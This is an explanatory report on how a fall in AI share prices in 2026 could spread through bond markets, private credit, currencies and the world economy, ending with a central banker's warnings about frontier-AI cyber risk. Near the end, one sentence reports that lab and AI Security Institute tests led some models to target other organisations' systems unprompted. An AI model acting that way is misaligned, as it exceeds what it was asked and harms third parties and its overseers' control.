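On 18 August 2026, the yield on 30-year Treasuries was at its highest since 2007. Investors feared that the war with Iran was about to escalate and worried about the American government's finances, according to Reuters' *Treasury Secretary Bessent doubles US long-bond buybacks* (2026).

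The next day the US Treasury said it would buy back more of its own long-term bonds (*Treasury Announces Increased Sizes of Nominal Long-End Liquidity Support Buybacks*, 2026). From 9 September until 4 November, the maximum for each purchase of bonds with 10 to 30 years left to run would be at least $4 billion, up from $2 billion. The Treasury described the larger purchases as support for liquidity, meaning they would make the bonds easier to trade. Many investors saw them as an attempt to hold down yields, but the Treasury did not set a ceiling on yields.

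Long-term American yields fell by as much as 0.1 percentage points on the day the US Treasury announced larger debt buybacks, and pulled European yields down with them, according to Reuters' *Global yields fall after US Treasury boosts debt buybacks* (2026). But by late September the ten-year yield had risen again to around 5.2 per cent, and many observers thought the buybacks had had little effect, according to Trading Economics' *US Treasuries Erase Buyback Gains* (2026). In October ten-year and 30-year yields both reached their highest levels since 2002, according to HedgeCo.Net.

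Even twenty buybacks of $4 billion each would total $80 billion, less than 0.3 per cent of all Treasuries. They also leave the total debt unchanged, because the government borrows to pay for them. The asset manager Robeco, in *US Treasuries buyback and impact on the Fed and markets* (2026), expected this borrowing to be mostly in short-term bills, which would make American debt even more sensitive to interest rates. CFR's *What the Treasury's buyback surprise says about the bond market* argues that lasting relief would require action on deficits and supply shortages, large purchases by the Federal Reserve, or a weaker outlook for growth and inflation.

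The French government bond market provided better evidence about hedge funds. In January the Banque de France (2026) called the market highly liquid and said it had been broadly stable in 2025, but warned that slow progress in reducing the deficit could weaken financial stability. By November, political and fiscal uncertainty had pushed up French yields. Market participants told the Bank of England that hedge funds were also reducing their leverage, and the Bank concluded that this had contributed to the rise.

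The French sell-off had little effect on other countries' bonds. The gap between buying and selling prices for gilts, which widens when dealers are nervous, stayed within its historical range, and the gilt repo market kept working normally. The episode is therefore evidence that hedge funds can deepen a fall in government bonds, but it is little evidence that the fall will spread. It also began with French politics, so it can't show how these funds would react to large losses on AI shares.

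### Private credit

Losses in private credit take longer to appear because the loans have no daily market price. The FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (May 2026) estimates the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, with about $1 trillion in the United States. The estimate covers only direct loans from nonbanks to medium-sized companies, and broader definitions give much larger totals.

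Outsiders can't easily tell how healthy private credit loans are. Most borrowers have no public credit rating, and those that rating agencies have assessed are often around single B, well below investment grade. One study the FSB cites found that about 1 per cent of private credit loans were in outright default. The figure rises to around 5 per cent if it includes loans whose terms lenders eased to prevent a default. Some borrowers also add their interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so a loan can look sound while the company is running out of money.

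AI-related companies accounted for 34 per cent of private credit deals in 2025, so a fall in AI valuations could directly cause some losses. Funds that have never lent to an AI company could also suffer if their investors want their money back.

Fund managers often revalue their loans only once a quarter, and they have considerable discretion over the values. Suppose a fund values its loans at 100, but bad news has reduced their true value to 90. If investors who own a fifth of the fund leave at the official value, they receive 20 for a stake worth 18. That leaves 70 for the remaining investors, whose stake was worth 72. Anyone who suspects that the official value is too high therefore has a reason to leave first.

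Most private credit funds prevent such a rush by locking up investors' money for years, but a growing minority allow withdrawals. About 20 per cent of private credit funds in the euro area are open-ended, and around three quarters of those let investors withdraw at least once a month. In the United States, retail investors' share of private credit assets has grown from almost nothing to about 13 per cent in a decade, partly through funds that offer periodic withdrawals.

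Several of these funds received unusually large withdrawal requests in early 2026. Some managers enforced their withdrawal limits, reportedly 5 per cent of the fund's value for some funds. This spared them from selling loans in a hurry, but the FSB noted that it may also have encouraged more requests. Investors who expect to receive only half of what they request have a reason to ask for twice what they want.

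A fall in shares could also reduce the supply of new loans. A pension fund might hold 60 per cent of its portfolio in shares, 30 per cent in bonds and 10 per cent in private credit. If the shares lose 40 per cent and the official value of the other holdings doesn't change, the portfolio shrinks by 24 per cent and private credit rises to 13 per cent of it. A fund that wants to keep private credit at 10 per cent will stop committing money to new loans, and companies that need to refinance will have fewer lenders to choose from.

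Banks are exposed mainly through the credit lines they give to private credit funds. FSB members counted about $220 billion in such lines, including amounts the funds hadn't yet drawn, while commercial data suggest the total is more than twice that. Either figure is small relative to the whole banking system, but some banks are much more exposed than others. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority found that at the end of 2023 the median banking group in its sample had lent 0.2 per cent of its assets to private credit lenders, while the most exposed group had lent 4.4 per cent.

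In a crisis, direct-lending funds could draw on their unused credit lines from banks. Vamvakidis and Wu note that the funds have promised to lend to companies on demand, and companies tend to use such promises when other funding is scarce. The funds would then need cash themselves, and if they drew on the lines, banks would be lending more to this market just when they had become less willing to do so.

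A bank may also be exposed to one company in several ways without realising it. Tricolor, an American car lender, and First Brands, a maker of car parts, both failed in September 2025. In some of the corporate failures around that time, banks had lent directly to the company, to private credit funds that had invested in it, and to other investors exposed to it. The failed companies' creditors were in 11 jurisdictions. Several lenders disclosed losses, but the effect on markets was small and brief.

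Insurers are better suited to long loans than funds that allow withdrawals, since many insurance policies run for decades. But insurers can still lose money, and they may rely on private ratings from small agencies that some analysts accuse of being too generous. The FSB estimates that private credit makes up roughly 10 per cent of North American life insurers' portfolios. Insurers with private equity backing now control nearly $900 billion of American insurance liabilities, up from $67 billion in 2012. In some cases the private equity firm that owns the insurer also manages the securities the insurer invests in, so the firm has an interest in both sides of the deal.

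The American private credit market has tripled since 2019, and the FSB considers private credit "untested" at its present size. The best evidence of its resilience comes from the pandemic, when private credit lenders kept lending while the markets for high-yield bonds and leveraged loans shrank sharply. But governments were giving companies extraordinary support at the time.

### Foreign investors and the dollar

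Foreign investors held about $17 trillion of American shares in June 2024, according to the US Treasury's annual survey. The S&P 500 had risen by almost 40 per cent by early November 2026, so the same holdings would now be worth about $24 trillion. If American shares fell by 45 per cent, as in the Bank of England's scenario, foreign investors would lose more than $10 trillion. Many of them are pension savers who own AI shares only because their fund follows an index.

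Private credit also crosses borders. According to the FSB, euro area lenders provide only about 20 per cent of the private credit that euro area companies borrow. Banks commonly lend to private credit funds against the funds' portfolios of loans, and about 70 per cent of such lending from the euro area goes to borrowers outside the EU, most of them with ties to the United States. An American fund that is short of cash could therefore stop lending to a German manufacturer, and the losses on its American loans could reach a French bank.

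A foreign shareholder's loss also depends on the dollar's exchange rate. If American shares fall by 20 per cent and the dollar loses 10 per cent against the euro, a European investor loses 28 per cent. If the dollar rises by 10 per cent instead, the loss is 12 per cent. The dollar has risen in many past crises because investors wanted safe American assets, but it fell in April 2025.

Many foreign investors hedge against a weaker dollar by agreeing to sell dollars later at a fixed price, and the IMF reported in October 2025 that this hedging had increased. The hedges lose money if the dollar rises. Suppose a European pension fund has hedged all of its $100 million of American shares, and the shares fall by 20 per cent while the dollar rises by 10 per cent. The fund now owes about $10 million in cash on the hedge. The stronger dollar offsets part of the shares' fall in euros, but the fund can't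 spend that gain without selling some of them. It may sell European government bonds instead, which would spread the effects of the fall in American shares to Europe's bond market.

Banks and insurers outside the United States also borrow dollars to buy American assets. They often use a foreign exchange swap, in which they exchange their own currency for dollars and agree to reverse the exchange weeks or months later. The Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2022 that nonbanks outside the United States owed about $25 trillion through swaps and similar contracts, which did not appear as debt on their balance sheets. A Japanese insurer that holds a ten-year American bond with three-month swaps has to renew its funding about 40 times. If banks are short of dollars at any renewal, the insurer has to pay more or sell the bond.

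The Federal Reserve can relieve such a shortage by lending dollars to other central banks, which then lend them to their countries' banks. It did this on a large scale in 2008 and 2020. Nonbanks usually can't borrow from a central bank, so they depend on banks to lend them the dollars. In April the FSB (2026) announced further work on foreign exchange and derivatives markets, where many of these obligations arise.

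Emerging economies are exposed because much of their foreign money comes from investors who can withdraw it quickly. The IMF's April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that foreign nonbank investors in these countries react more strongly to changes in global risk than residents do. The IMF says the danger is greatest for countries with high debts, small foreign currency reserves or weak institutions.

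When a global fund loses money on AI shares and its customers ask for cash, it may sell bonds from Brazil or Indonesia along with other assets. It then exchanges the proceeds for dollars, which weakens the local currency. If the currency loses 20 per cent of its value against the dollar, a local company with dollar debts owes 25 per cent more on them in local currency. The central bank can support the currency by selling its dollar reserves or raising interest rates, but reserves are limited and higher rates hurt local borrowers.

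In October 2026 most investors were not yet demanding much extra yield to lend to emerging economies, but Vamvakidis and Wu warned that repeated shocks had reduced these countries' buffers. AI companies make up a large part of the stock market in Taiwan and South Korea, so a sell-off there would begin with local shares, and foreign investors might sell even if they had no losses elsewhere.

### Several channels at once

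A single hedge fund can connect shares, bonds and bank lending. Suppose it has 10 of its own money. It buys 12 of AI shares with 6 of its own and 6 borrowed from its prime broker, and uses its other 4 to hold 200 of government bonds at a 2 per cent haircut. The shares then fall by a quarter, to 9, which cuts the fund's stake in them from 6 to 3. If the broker requires a stake of half the shares' value, or 4.5, the fund has to raise another 1.5.

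It could sell 3 of shares and repay part of the loan, or it could keep the shares and sell 75 of bonds, which would free 1.5 of its own money. A manager who thinks the shares are now cheap, or fears that selling them would lower the price further, may prefer to sell the bonds.

After selling the 75, the fund has 125 of bonds and 2.5 of its own money behind them. If many funds have made the same choice, bond prices become volatile and repo lenders may raise the haircut to 4 per cent. The fund can then hold only 62.5 of bonds, so a loss of 3 on shares has led it to sell 137.5 in total. The example is extreme, because funds usually keep spare cash to avoid such sales, but it shows how a loss in one market can cause much larger sales in another.

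The bond sales would raise yields, which would lower the value of AI shares again and raise refinancing costs for AI companies and governments. Banks that had lent to hedge funds might also lend less to other customers, including foreign investors who need dollars. Vamvakidis and Wu add that pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers and hold more assets that are hard to sell. If several of them needed cash at the same time, they would probably sell their government bonds and listed shares, since they couldn't quickly sell private loans.

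These effects would arrive at different times. A repo lender can demand more money the next morning, but a private credit fund may not lower its valuations until the end of the quarter, and many of its investors can't withdraw their money for years. Private credit would therefore be more likely to prolong a crisis than to set off the first panic.

### How far the stress spread in autumn 2026

The Bank of England reported limited spillovers in November, which is some evidence against these fears. AI shares swung sharply that autumn while government bond yields were already high. If every large fall in AI shares led to heavy bond sales, there should have been clearer signs of it then.

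When hedge funds sold gilts after the Middle East conflict began in 2026, repo markets kept working and investors absorbed the sales. The Bank of England partly credited the greater resilience of leveraged pension strategies and money market funds. In the autumn of 2022, British pension funds using those strategies had to sell gilts so fast that the Bank bought about £19 billion of them to stop the fall in prices. Regulators have since required the funds behind these strategies to hold larger reserves against higher yields. Hedge funds also had less to sell in 2026 because they had somewhat reduced their net repo borrowing against gilts between July and November.

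Luck probably also helped, because AI shares recovered part of their losses within days. Lenders therefore had less reason to demand more collateral, and private credit investors had little time to react. A fall that lasted for months would put more pressure on both groups. The Bank still considered hedge funds' leverage high by historical standards.

Banks are in a better position than they were in 2008. The ECB does not consider euro area banks materially exposed to a correction in AI-related assets and describes them as profitable, with ample liquidity and capital. It warns, however, that losses could reach them through nonbanks. In the IMF's stress test, global banks as a group withstood the adverse scenario, but banks with 22 per cent of the world's banking assets ended it with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. A bank in that position can still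 be solvent and pay its depositors, but it would have to raise capital or cut lending.

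## How a fall in AI shares could become a global downturn

Most people own few AI shares or none, and a market crash will affect them only if they lose work or orders, or cannot get a loan. That can happen when shareholders spend less, companies stop building data centres and lenders become more cautious. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said in October that a slowdown in the AI industry "would be felt across the world", according to AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026).

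The world economy can suffer a downturn without shrinking. By the IMF's measure, it grew by about 2.5 per cent in 2001, a poor year after the dot-com crash, but shrank slightly in 2009. The IMF expects growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027 (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, Reuters).

### The wealth effect

People whose shares lose value tend to spend less, because they feel poorer or need to save more for retirement. Economists call this the *wealth effect*. The table shows the estimated effect for the United States in round numbers.

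| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Households' loss | 20% of $50 trillion of shares | $10 trillion |
| Cut in yearly spending | 3 cents for each dollar lost | $300 billion |
| Size relative to the economy | $300 billion out of $30 trillion | 1% |

All three inputs are close to the real values. American households held more than $50 trillion of shares by the end of 2025, including those held through funds and pensions, according to the Federal Reserve's financial accounts. US GDP passed an annual rate of $30 trillion during 2025.

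The figure of 3 cents is harder to estimate, because good economic news raises share prices and spending at the same time. In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek addressed this by comparing American counties. When share prices rose, local employment and pay rose more in counties whose residents owned more shares, and the extra jobs were in businesses that serve local customers. They estimated that people spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. They also calculated that a 20 per cent rise in share prices would increase the country's total pay by at least 1.7 per cent after two years if the central bank did nothing to offset it. A fall of the same size might have roughly the opposite effect.

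Other economists have found smaller and larger effects. At 2 cents per dollar of lost wealth, the spending loss in the table would be 0.7 per cent of GDP, and at 5 cents it would be 1.7 per cent. A larger fall in share prices, such as the 45 per cent in the Bank of England's scenario, would cost households $22.5 trillion and, at 3 cents, reduce spending by about 2.3 per cent of GDP.

Each dollar lost on shares reduces household spending only slightly, partly because the richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the shares held by households. They can lose a lot and keep spending by saving less.

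A quick fall after a quick rise may also do less harm than the table implies. A 20 per cent fall from early November's level would have taken the S&P 500 back to about 6,060, its level in June 2025. People who hadn't yet adjusted their spending to the latest gains would have little to cut. But the IMF wrote in October 2025 that large capital gains were sustaining consumption, so many people had probably adjusted already.

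The American stock market has also grown much larger relative to the economy. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) puts the value of American shares at 226 per cent of a year's output in January 2026, compared with 132 per cent in 2001. A 20 per cent fall would therefore wipe out share value equal to 45 per cent of a year's output. In 2001, a loss of that size relative to output would have required a 34 per cent fall.

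American consumers account for nearly 20 per cent of world GDP, according to Wattret (2025), an economist at S&P Global. If they spent $300 billion less, the direct loss would be only about 0.25 per cent of world output. A wealth effect alone would therefore not cause a global downturn.

### Data centres, exports and ordinary loans

AI investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If it rises from 3 per cent of GDP last year to 3.6 per cent this year, it contributes about 0.6 percentage points to growth. If it stays at 3.6 per cent next year, it contributes almost nothing, even though builders are as busy as before. If companies instead cut it by a third, to 2.4 per cent, it subtracts 1.2 points.

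Other countries share in this gain or loss because American data centres contain a lot of imported equipment. If half of data-centre spending goes on imports, a cut in that spending equal to 1.2 per cent of GDP reduces American output by only 0.6 per cent, and foreign suppliers lose the rest.

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure over the seven years to 2032, about 3.6 per cent of GDP a year on average, according to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site relaying The Wall Street Journal. That would exceed spending on building the railways, the electricity grid and the internet. By January, technology spending had already reached its highest share of American output in more than two decades, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction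 Risk*.

Some widely repeated figures exaggerate how much American growth depends on AI. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. This category includes many computers and programs that have little to do with AI, and the figure doesn't subtract imports. According to the IMF's April 2026 outlook, the economy grew by only 0.5 per cent in late 2025 despite strong technology spending, so this spending couldn't make up for weakness elsewhere.

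The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 per cent in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Subtracting 1 percentage point for lost household spending and 0.6 for cancelled data centres would leave growth of roughly 0.7 per cent, which is weak but not a recession. The two losses might not come in the same year, since companies usually finish buildings they have started and households adjust slowly. On the other hand, this estimate leaves out tighter credit and lower spending by people who lose their jobs.

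Asia's exporters could suffer sooner. The IMF raised its forecasts most for countries that supply AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, Lawder reported. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were a fifth higher. Reversing an 80 per cent rise would mean a 44 per cent fall. Some of the rise probably reflects higher chip prices, and a fall in those prices would hurt profits and tax revenue more than jobs.

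These countries have few other large customers for AI equipment. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI-related equipment. According to 凤凰网, the export boom has hidden weak consumption in Asia, so local shoppers are unlikely to make up for lost orders. In 2001, the economies of Taiwan and Singapore shrank when American companies bought less technology.

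World growth is also concentrated in fewer countries. Thirty-two account for 95 per cent of it, down from 54 in the IMF's April calculation.

Tighter credit could spread the downturn to companies that have no connection with AI. For example, a furniture maker that earns $10 million a year before interest and owes $100 million at 6 per cent makes a profit of $4 million. If it has to renew the loan at 9 per cent, its profit falls to $1 million, and it may cancel a new workshop or lay off staff. Laid-off workers would then spend less, even if they had never owned shares.

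Investors briefly became more cautious about AI companies in October. During the week of the IMF's annual meetings, chip shares and the bonds of AI infrastructure companies such as CoreWeave fell, and two Australian data-centre companies suspended plans to sell shares to the public. Ordinary borrowers would be affected only if such caution lasted and spread.

### What the published scenarios assume and find

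Economists test these steps together by changing the assumptions in a forecast and comparing the result with the original forecast, or baseline. The table lists four estimates of an AI-led fall.

| Source | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, scenario from October 2025 that it cited again in January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter financial conditions | World growth 0.4 points below the baseline |
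| Gita Gopinath, October 2025 | Crash on the scale of the dot-com one; effect on household spending only | American GDP growth about 2 points lower |
| Fitch, September 2026 | Sharp fall in shares, cuts in AI investment | American recession; world growth below 1% in 2027 |
| IMF, October 2026 | American shares fall by 20%, financial conditions tighten significantly | World GDP 1.1% below the baseline by 2028 |

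Gopinath was the IMF's second-in-command until the summer of 2025 and then returned to Harvard. She estimated in The Economist that a crash of this kind would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion, and would cut growth in American consumption by 3.5 percentage points. Americans spend about $20 trillion a year, so that is around $700 billion, or 3.5 cents for each dollar households lost. This is nearly the same wealth effect as in the table above, applied to a loss twice as large. She did not count any fall in investment, so the total damage could be greater.

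The most detailed scenario is in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October. Deniz Igan of the IMF explained the results to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. In the scenario, AI fails to raise productivity as expected, investors lower their estimates of technology companies' profits, and American shares fall by 20 per cent. By 2028 GDP is below the baseline by 1.8 per cent in the United States and 1.7 per cent in Asia. By a simple calculation, a 20 per cent fall in shares would reduce household spending by 1 per cent of American GDP, which could explain a little over half of the American figure. Weaker investment and tighter credit would explain most of the rest.

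The world economy would still grow in that scenario. If the loss of 1.1 per cent built up evenly over two years, it would lower annual growth by about half a percentage point, from around 3.4 per cent to just under 3. If it all came in 2027, growth would be 2.3 per cent, slightly lower than in 2001.

According to the Wall Street Journal's account, which 凤凰网 relayed, the same scenario would lower world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with Igan's figure of GDP 1.1 per cent below the baseline at the end of 2028. If both were right, GDP would have to be slightly above the baseline in 2027. The 1.3-point figure may be the top of a range. Igan's figure is safer to use because she works on the forecasts.

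Fitch, a rating agency, expects far more damage, according to Times of Oman's *AI-driven market correction could push US into recession, global growth below 1%* (2026). Part of the difference arises because Fitch weights countries by the dollar value of their output, whereas the IMF's main figure adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which gives fast-growing economies such as India more weight. World growth in an ordinary year is about 2.5 per cent by Fitch's method and over 3 per cent by the IMF's. A drop from 2.5 per cent to less than 1 per cent would still be a severe downturn. Fitch's scenario combines a sharp fall in shares with a retreat from AI investment, while the IMF's assumes a 20 per cent fall, which is modest for shares that investors consider expensive.

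The IMF's estimates of 0.4 and 1.1, made within a year of each other, can't be compared directly because the first is a loss of growth and the second is a gap in the level of GDP that builds up by 2028. The AI industry has also grown since 2025, so the same percentage fall in its shares or investment would now do more harm.

None of these scenarios is a forecast, and the IMF did not say which of its three AI scenarios was most likely. In the favourable one, AI spreads quickly and world GDP is 0.6 per cent above the baseline by 2029. In the other, AI works but chipmakers can't keep up with demand, so world GDP is only 0.2 per cent above the baseline by 2029, and American inflation is 0.4 points higher by 2028. The Federal Reserve then raises interest rates by about 0.7 points more than in the baseline. Those higher rates could also bring share prices down, even though the technology had succeeded.

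The long-run benefits of AI could be much larger than the losses in the IMF's bad scenario. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) puts the possible gain at around half a percentage point of extra world growth a year over the next decade, or about 5 per cent of output in total. A crash might delay these gains without cancelling them, but later gains would do little for a Korean factory worker who lost a job in 2027.

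The IMF also set out a separate scenario for stress in commodity and bond markets. Bailey feared that several weaknesses would cause trouble at the same time, which would combine this stress with the fall in shares. The losses could then be larger than those of the two scenarios added together, because falling government bond prices would make it harder for governments to respond to the fall in shares.

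### Lessons from 2000 and 2008

American shares fell by about half after the dot-com boom and by slightly more during the financial crisis, but the recession that came with the crisis was far worse.

| | After the dot-com boom | During the financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% (2000–2002) | 57% (2007–2009) |
| Length of the American recession | 8 months | 18 months |
| Fall in American output | Less than 0.5% | About 4% |
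| Highest unemployment rate | 6.3% | 10% |
| Who bore the main losses | Shareholders | Homeowners, banks and other lenders |

Shareholders in failed internet companies had mostly not borrowed the money they lost. Telecommunications companies defaulted on large debts, but banks stayed healthy enough to keep lending. House prices went on rising, so many families whose shares had fallen still felt rich. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5 per cent to 1.75 per cent during 2001, and Congress cut taxes.

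The losses of 2008 began with mortgages. American households had about $10 trillion of mortgage debt, equal to roughly 70 per cent of GDP. When house prices fell, many families owed more than their homes were worth, and banks that had borrowed heavily could not absorb the defaults. Households also cut their spending. *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump* (Mian, Rao and Sufi, 2013) estimates that they spent 5 to 7 cents less for each dollar of housing wealth they lost, with larger cuts among families with heavy debts.

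The boom of 2026 looks more like the dot-com boom because investors are paying for a new technology whose profits lie mostly in the future, and the losses would fall first on shareholders, many of them wealthy. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that shares were less overvalued than before the 2001 bust because companies were earning more, according to The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists*.

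AI financing is beginning to look more like the borrowing that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, as companies borrow more, often through arrangements that outsiders struggle to follow. But the amounts are still much smaller than they were then. The large technology companies' recorded debt and other commitments total about $4 trillion, or 13 per cent of American GDP, and most of this is future rent and purchases that profitable companies can probably afford. A default by a data-centre operator would also not cause a family to lose its home, as a mortgage default can.

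A crash in AI shares alone would therefore most likely cause a recession closer to that of 2001 than that of 2008. It could still be deeper than in 2001, because Americans now have more money in shares. Foreign investors also own much more of the American market than they did then, so they would bear more of the loss. A repeat of 2008 would require large losses at the institutions that lend to everyone else, and AI debt is not yet big enough to cause those by itself. That may change if companies keep borrowing at their 2026 pace for several more years.

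### What could soften the fall

Central banks usually respond to a crash by cutting interest rates, which helps borrowers and supports share prices. High inflation makes this harder in 2026. Kurtenbach reported that the IMF expects world inflation of 4.7 per cent this year and 4.1 per cent in 2027. According to ThaiPublica (2026), a Thai news site that covered the IMF's press briefing, the war has made energy scarcer and AI investment has raised demand, both of which push prices up. By mid-October the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank had begun to raise rates.

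An AI crash would reduce this inflation. Companies would need less electricity, fewer chips and fewer construction workers, and a weaker world economy would burn less oil. Central banks that have raised rates also have more room to cut them. They could therefore respond faster than today's inflation suggests, if energy supplies recover. The IMF's baseline assumes oil and gas will flow through the Strait of Hormuz again by March.

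Cutting interest rates could be harder for the United States than for other countries, because the IMF's scenario includes a weaker dollar. A 10 per cent fall in the dollar would make imports more expensive for Americans just as their shares lost value. American exporters would gain, but their customers abroad would also have less money to spend.

Governments can also spend more or cut taxes. Economists surveyed in September for the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) considered such support the main source of resilience since 2020, but expected it to play a smaller role in future because governments have less room to respond. The Bank of England reached the same conclusion in November because public debt was still rising relative to GDP around the world.

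In 2000 the American government had a budget surplus of more than 2 per cent of GDP, so it could cut taxes the following year without alarming lenders. In 2026 it had a large deficit. A crash would widen that deficit even before Congress voted for any help, because people pay less capital gains tax when shares fall and claim more benefits when they lose their jobs. The government can still borrow, and in a recession many investors would want to buy its bonds. But if bond yields rose when it announced a rescue package, higher borrowing costs for households and companies would offset some of the benefit.

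The world economy has also used up part of its protection against the energy shock. Countries have drawn on oil reserves, found other suppliers and used energy more efficiently. The IMF estimates that without these adjustments, world growth in 2026 would have been 2.5 per cent instead of 3.1. Some of these adjustments are reaching their limits, according to ThaiPublica, and oil already taken from reserves won't be available in 2027.

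Bank capital is the strongest protection. British banks passed a 2025 stress test that assumed unemployment would double, house prices would plummet and the economy would shrink by 5 per cent, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. That recession would be deeper than America's in 2008, and the fall in output nearly three times the American loss in the IMF's AI scenario. The Bank of England was confident enough to plan the first cut in banks' capital requirements since the financial crisis, the BBC reported. Banks that can survive such losses are less likely to stop lending to sound companies, which is how the 2008 crisis reached so many people. Bank capital does much less to protect companies that borrow from private credit funds, whose investors may refuse to provide new money after a crash.

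## What Bailey urged, and what authorities can do about valuations and debt

Nearly everything Bailey asked for in August concerned computer security. He wanted governments to manage the release of powerful AI models, and banks and their technology suppliers to prepare for attacks. He proposed nothing comparable for share prices or borrowing.

| Risk Bailey described | Whom he asked to act | What he asked for |
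|---|---|---|
| Attackers gain powerful AI models | Governments | Support for safe and responsible release and deployment |
| Attackers find software flaws before firms fix them | Financial firms and technology providers | Better vulnerability management |
| An attack disables a firm's core systems | Financial firms and technology providers | Stronger response and recovery, including rebuilding from "bare metal" |
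| Many firms stop working at once | Financial firms and technology providers | Preparation for simultaneous disruption |
| A supplier that many firms share breaks down | Critical technology providers and other common suppliers | Resilience |
| Stretched valuations | Nobody | No specific measure |
| Leverage in shares and government bonds | Nobody | No specific measure |
| Private credit | Nobody | No specific measure |

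Regulation Tomorrow's topic-by-topic summary of the letter lists priorities for action only under frontier AI. The FSB's press release likewise contains requests about the cyber risk but only a warning about the market risks.

### How a cyberattack could start a correction

A cyberattack may leave a bank unable to pay anyone even if it has plenty of money. Suppose a hedge fund keeps $100 million at a bank, and its broker demands $50 million by noon because shares have fallen. If the bank's systems are down, the fund can't send the money, and the broker may sell the fund's shares even though the fund has twice the cash it needs. Dealers who can't see their own positions may also stop quoting prices, and people who can't log in to one bank may start withdrawing money from others.

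Shared suppliers make it more likely that many firms will fail together. If three banks have independent outages, each on one day in a hundred, all three will be down on the same day only once in a million days. If they all depend on one cloud provider that fails on one day in a hundred, all three will be down on those days. Bailey added that differences in national laws, cyber defences and recovery capabilities could let an incident in one country cause damage in another, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

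The largest cloud providers are also hyperscalers, whose shares make up a large part of the American stock index and whose bonds many insurers and pension funds own. A serious attack on one of them could therefore disrupt banking and lower the provider's share price at the same time.

Past incidents did much less damage than this. In November 2023 a ransomware attack on the American brokerage unit of ICBC, China's largest bank, stopped it from settling some trades in US Treasuries, but the wider market kept working. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. The S&P 500 fell by less than 1 per cent that day. But CrowdStrike published a fix within hours, whereas an attacker would try to delay recovery for as long as possible.

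AI makes cyber attacks faster and lets less skilled attackers carry them out. Australian regulators warned in August that software flaws which might once have taken experts months to find could now be found and exploited in minutes, according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*. GPT-6 Astra came out three days after the FSB published Bailey's letter. OpenAI said that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute have also led some models to target other organisations' systems without being told to, as Martin (2026) recalled in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’ to global financial*.

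### What banks and their suppliers would have to do

*Vulnerability management* means finding and fixing flaws in one's own systems, usually by installing updates called patches. A bank that takes 30 days to install a patch is safe if attackers need 60 days to exploit the flaw, but it is exposed for 29 days if they need only one. Patching faster has its own risk, as the CrowdStrike update showed, because a bank that skips its usual tests may break something. FSB members said at their June meeting that rushed or careless patching could spread problems, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

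Rebuilding from "bare metal" means starting with computers that have nothing installed on them, not even an operating system, and restoring software and data from clean copies. A bank needs this ability because its normal backups may be unsafe. If attackers entered the system a month before anyone noticed, last night's backup contains their software. The bank must use an older copy, or one it keeps separate, and then re-enter every payment made since. A bank that has never practised this could take weeks.

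One central banker has considered going further, in a speech on the Bank for International Settlements website. Bank customers have deposit insurance if their bank fails financially, but no similar protection if its computers fail. The speaker asked whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions. Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022 to keep a network of bank branches open during power cuts, is a precedent. The speaker also wanted authorities to treat disruption at many firms as more likely and to run stress tests for it.

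Regulators already have some power over shared suppliers. In November 2025 the European Union's financial supervisors designated 19 technology companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to its financial sector, which brought them under direct oversight. A British law has allowed similar oversight since January 2025. The FSB also has recommendations on the subject, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has a section on how members are implementing them.

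Bailey's requests to firms mostly reinforce existing work. The Bank of England, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury had jointly told firms to strengthen their governance and vulnerability management, according to Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance*. Pinsent Masons reports that three EU supervisors made similar suggestions in the summer.

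### Controlling the release of AI models

Bailey's request to governments is more ambitious, because finance ministries and central banks seldom regulate AI developers. He wrote that many jurisdictions lacked procedures for overseeing how developers build the most advanced models and make them available, Pinsent Masons reports. (The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026) applied this to "G20 countries", which is broader than "many jurisdictions".)

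There is a good economic argument for acting at this stage, because one developer can make thousands of banks, hospitals and power companies a little safer by testing a model and blocking its most dangerous uses. Otherwise, each of them has to defend itself, and attackers only have to find the one with the weakest defences.

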